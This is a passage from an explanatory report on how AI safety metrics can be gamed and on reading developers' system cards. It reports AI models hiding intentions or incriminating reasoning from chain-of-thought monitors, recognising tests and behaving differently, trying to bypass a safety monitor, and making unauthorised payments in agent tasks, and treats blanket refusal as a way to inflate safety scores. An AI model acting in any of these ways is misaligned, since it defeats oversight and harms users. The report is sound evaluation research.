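An evaluator can test how a metric responds to optimisation before anyone has a reason to exploit it. The easiest test is to score policies that ignore the question, such as refusing everything, returning an empty answer or always choosing the same label. On R-Judge, this would have shown that always answering "unsafe" outscores several real models. The evaluator should also search for constant answers that score well, since the first ones Zheng and colleagues tried almost never won.

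The next step is to optimise only the nuisance feature. If a scorer may reward a confident tone, the evaluator could take a fixed set of answers, rewrite each in several tones without changing its content, and keep the highest-scoring version of each. The gain shows how much the score can rise through tone alone. In the two-variable model, if rewriting can raise $N$ by 1.5, the score rises by 1.05, or 1.1 standard deviations, which would lift an average model above 86% of the panel.

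Then the evaluator optimises the metric and checks the result with an independent measure of the target, such as expert review of a sample of answers. A simple way to optimise it is to make 16 candidate versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. The expected results in the two-variable model depend on how the candidates differ.

| How the score rises | Gain in S | Gain in T predicted from past models | Actual gain in T |
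|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 16 past models | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Choosing the best of 16 candidates in which T and N vary independently | 1.35 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Raising N alone by 3 | 2.10 | 1.97 | 0.00 |

The share of the predicted gain that appears is 100% in the first case, 55% in the second and zero in the third. Reporting this share is more informative than saying the metric "passed", because a metric can remain partly useful. The evaluator should repeat the test with more candidates, and with training if possible, since a metric may be reliable when someone picks from 16 versions but fail when a model is trained for thousands of steps to improve it.

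The independent measure stays independent only if nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. A developer who releases the best of 27 candidates according to expert reviews has optimised for those reviews. Hiding the test does not prevent this, because a developer who sees the scores can still select on them. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish the scores of all submitted versions, including private ones, and limit how many a company can test at once. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena, even though users write their own prompts.

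Developers can choose not to train against some measures, such as a model's chain of thought. METR finds OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought reassuring, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out.

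### Does combining metrics help?

Averaging several metrics makes gaming harder only if they have different nuisance features. Suppose four metrics each give the target a weight of 0.3 and some nuisance feature a weight of 0.7. If all four respond to the same nuisance feature, raising it by 3 lifts their average by 2.1, the same as with one metric. If each responds to a different one, raising one by 3 lifts the average by only 0.53, and a developer has to raise all four by 3 to gain 2.1. Requiring a model to pass every metric separately has the same weakness, because a shared feature raises every score at once.

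Published results suggest that metrics often share weaknesses. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench have different questions and scoring forms, but all three used the same GPT-4 judge, and Zheng and colleagues achieved top scores on each by giving the same answer to every question. Zhao and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts did not reliably stop near-empty answers from passing and sometimes made the problem worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a chat model, using a group of reward models raised the true reward only slightly above that of the base policy.

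The evaluator can check whether metrics depend on the same nuisance feature by optimising that feature and recording every metric. If all the scores rise, they count as one piece of evidence against that kind of gaming, even if they correlate only weakly on existing models.

A better combination uses metrics that respond to the nuisance in opposite directions. If one metric is $0.3T + 0.7N$ and another is $0.3T - 0.7N$, their average is $0.3T$, so changing $N$ does not affect it. For example, a general readiness to refuse raises a model's score for refusing harmful requests but lowers its score for answering harmless ones, so the two effects offset each other. This pairing does not protect against test recognition, because a model that recognises both tests can score well on both and behave differently in ordinary use.

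## Reporting the checks and repeating them on new models

Most people who read a published safety score cannot rerun the test, because they lack the prompts, the individual answers or access to the model. They depend on the evaluator to publish enough to judge what the score responds to. A short checklist covers most of the problems described so far:

- The property the score is meant to measure and the decision it should inform. Whether capability or readiness to refuse counts as a nuisance depends on both.
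- The models tested, with their versions, the dates and any filters around them. A correlation found on one panel may not hold on another, and the same model can behave differently under other safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers one model released in two forms with different safeguards.
- The nuisance features the evaluator considered, including any left untested. Otherwise readers cannot tell a feature that proved harmless from one that nobody thought of.
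- How far the score depends on each feature, with an interval. A remark that the evaluator "controlled for length" does not reveal how much influence length had, or how much remains.
- The scores of policies that ignore the question. An F1 of 0.69 on R-Judge looks respectable until the reader learns that always answering "unsafe" achieves it.
- The number of missing or unreadable outputs, and the score with all of them counted first as safe and then as unsafe. Two models can have equal scores on very different shares of the test.

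### What published benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts found that 78.2% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

Many benchmarks also tested skills they were not meant to measure. For example, 21.1% required a particular output format, such as JSON, that can be hard for models to produce. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

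One of the review's eight recommendations is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". This means testing the unwanted skills separately, allowing retries when a model gets the format wrong, and checking any program that extracts answers from the model's text. Bean and colleagues also advise designers to examine whether models' errors have causes unrelated to the target.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.524). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment.

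*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks and finds similar gaps. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty, they usually add a disclaimer rather than measure it. About 79% reduce safety mainly to a pass rate, which counts a mildly rude reply and a usable weapon recipe as equal failures if both are labeled unsafe. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative trends.

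### A standard form

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) propose a 27-question form for describing any AI evaluation. The questions cover who made the evaluation and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is.

The part on reliability includes confound controls, which check that the score does not come from an unintended feature. The evaluator can list tests that remove a supposedly essential component, changes that should not improve the score, pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and examples designed to exploit shortcuts. A separate entry for baselines covers random guessing and simple rules, so constant policies would fit there.

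A completed form can still omit the feature that matters most. In the researchers' own example for MT-Bench, the form records that the evaluators swapped the order of the answers to control for the GPT-4 judge's position bias. It also records that the judge "prefers certain styles", but it doesn't include the size of that effect or mention that answer length or general capability could affect the score. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.79 between MT-Bench scores and capability. In the example for ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the entry for baseline models is blank.

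### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's behaviour and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several checks for nuisance features, though some prominent scores lack such checks.

The clearest check is on HealthBench, which scores health advice against a list of criteria. Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

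| Model | Raw score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Astra ranks third of these four models on the raw score and first after the length adjustment. OpenAI publishes the raw scores and the lengths, so a reader can calculate that Astra ranks first under any penalty above about 1.7 points per 500 characters. The right penalty is debatable because, as OpenAI acknowledges, "longer answers may be better when they include additional valuable information". The table gives no intervals.

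OpenAI also plots each model's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. Refusing more therefore can't be the only reason Astra looks safer.

Anthropic does something similar for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that replies with "an excessively discouraging, dismissive, or moralizing tone" became slightly more common. A model that criticized every idea would score well on a sycophancy test, so readers need the second result to interpret the first.

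Other scores in the Astra card have no such counterpart. In simulated office work, 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 3.4% of Astra's had a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment. The table omits how often either model finished the task, and an agent that did nothing would score 0%. In another test, a safety monitor has just blocked the model's command, and giving up counts as a pass. Astra never tried to bypass the monitor, but a model that always gave up would get the same result.

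OpenAI reports Astra's jailbreak resistance with 95% intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which helps show that Astra did not merely learn to resist one attacker. But the comparison is unfair to older models, because OpenAI says the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models".

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, independently of each other. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second only 10% of the time, although they are equally safe overall. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without looking at either model's failures.

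The most thorough check concerns evaluation awareness. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had Sol and Astra each write the final turn, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a 53% reduction. Astra's reasoning also more often showed awareness of being tested, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model voiced this awareness, the reduction was 57%, so voiced awareness does not explain the result.

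The size of the improvement is still uncertain. If the flags are independent, a standard approximation puts the reduction between about 30% and 69%. The monitor also judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is "less likely to include incriminating information" there. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI recalculated the comparison to allow for evaluation awareness, but not for this. One way to do so would be to count only misbehaviour visible in the models' actions.

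Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. It found voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an Anthropic card, also points out that many of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI's card has a similar weakness in places. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the simulated coding sessions looked real, and another OpenAI model looked for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded.

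### Should the control be part of the metric?

Researchers disagree about whether better reporting is enough. A metric that rises with capability can still be useful under a rule that people compare methods only on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues argue that people ignore such rules, so designers should instead choose metrics that do not rise with capability.

The low rate of statistical testing in Bean and colleagues' review supports their pessimism, since researchers have long known that they should report uncertainty. But it shows only what happens when reporting is mostly voluntary. A conference or regulator that rejected incomplete reports might get better results. Ren and colleagues' own proposal, that designers report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, is also voluntary.

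The opposing view is that validity depends on how a score is used, so nobody can build it in once for every use. Bordes and colleagues write that "the same measurement approach may be appropriate for one purpose but inadequate for another". For example, someone choosing between models needs a fair comparison, while a regulator may care more about rare but serious failures.

For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates the burden of potential harm from chatbots' replies to US teenagers about suicide attempts by combining the quality of the replies with the number of teenagers likely to use each chatbot. The estimated burden was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases. OpenAI's product had about 20 times as many of these conversations, so its burden per conversation was roughly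 a third lower.

No correction built into the score could suit both a health agency deciding which company to contact first and a school choosing a chatbot. The agency would want the score to include the number of users, but the school would not, because a product's popularity elsewhere doesn't affect the replies its pupils receive.

Some features are unwanted in nearly every use, and designers can remove them from the task itself. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a model can reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as $12 \times 7 + 5$, which the scoring program calculates. This prevents arithmetic mistakes without relying on anyone to follow a rule.

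Where uses differ, the evaluator can publish the adjusted score with the figures used to calculate it, as OpenAI did for HealthBench. This also lets readers find and correct mistakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse 15.2% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of real queries, so the product is about 0.9%. The paper's table lists these inputs but gives the product as about 0.12%, and its figure for violence and extremism does not match the listed inputs either.

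### When to repeat a check

A check's result applies to the models, test and scorer used, and it can become outdated when any of them changes. The most common reason to repeat a check is a new model. For example, the correlation Wang and colleagues found between capability and misalignment safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 as they added models.

A new model's nuisance features can change even if the model is no more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it found no new alignment properties of concern. The capability comparison helps bound estimates of the harm Opus 5 could do, but a less capable model could still refuse more readily or recognise tests more often.

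The checks for constant policies and missing outputs take almost no work, so evaluators can report them at every release. Updating a correlation across a panel requires new results from many models, so an evaluator might do it when a new generation arrives or developers change their training methods. Once developers start to train on a metric or use it to select models, the evaluator should also repeat the optimisation test.

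A change to the test or the scorer can look like a change in the model. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

Running an old model on the new version of a test separates the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the model. Suppose the old model scored 80 on the old version and the new model scores 88 on the new one. If the old model scores 86 on the new version, only 2 of the 8 points reflect a difference between the models. This works only if the evaluator can still run the old model and the records are exact. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the access dates, model settings, system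 prompts, scoring rules and version of any AI judge.

Evaluators also need a new test when scores approach the maximum. Astra reached 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether users can override a developer's instructions. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of planted instructions because recent models do almost perfectly on them. As with XSTest, the scores vary too little for evaluators to learn much about what affects them.

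The checks can also become less reliable over time. Excluding cases in which a model mentions a test works only while the model states that it recognises the test. OpenAI tracks how often Astra acted on stated reasoning about oversight at different stages of training, because such reasoning may not stay readable. If a later model mentions tests less often, an evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour in real use, to tell whether it recognises fewer tests or only mentions them less.
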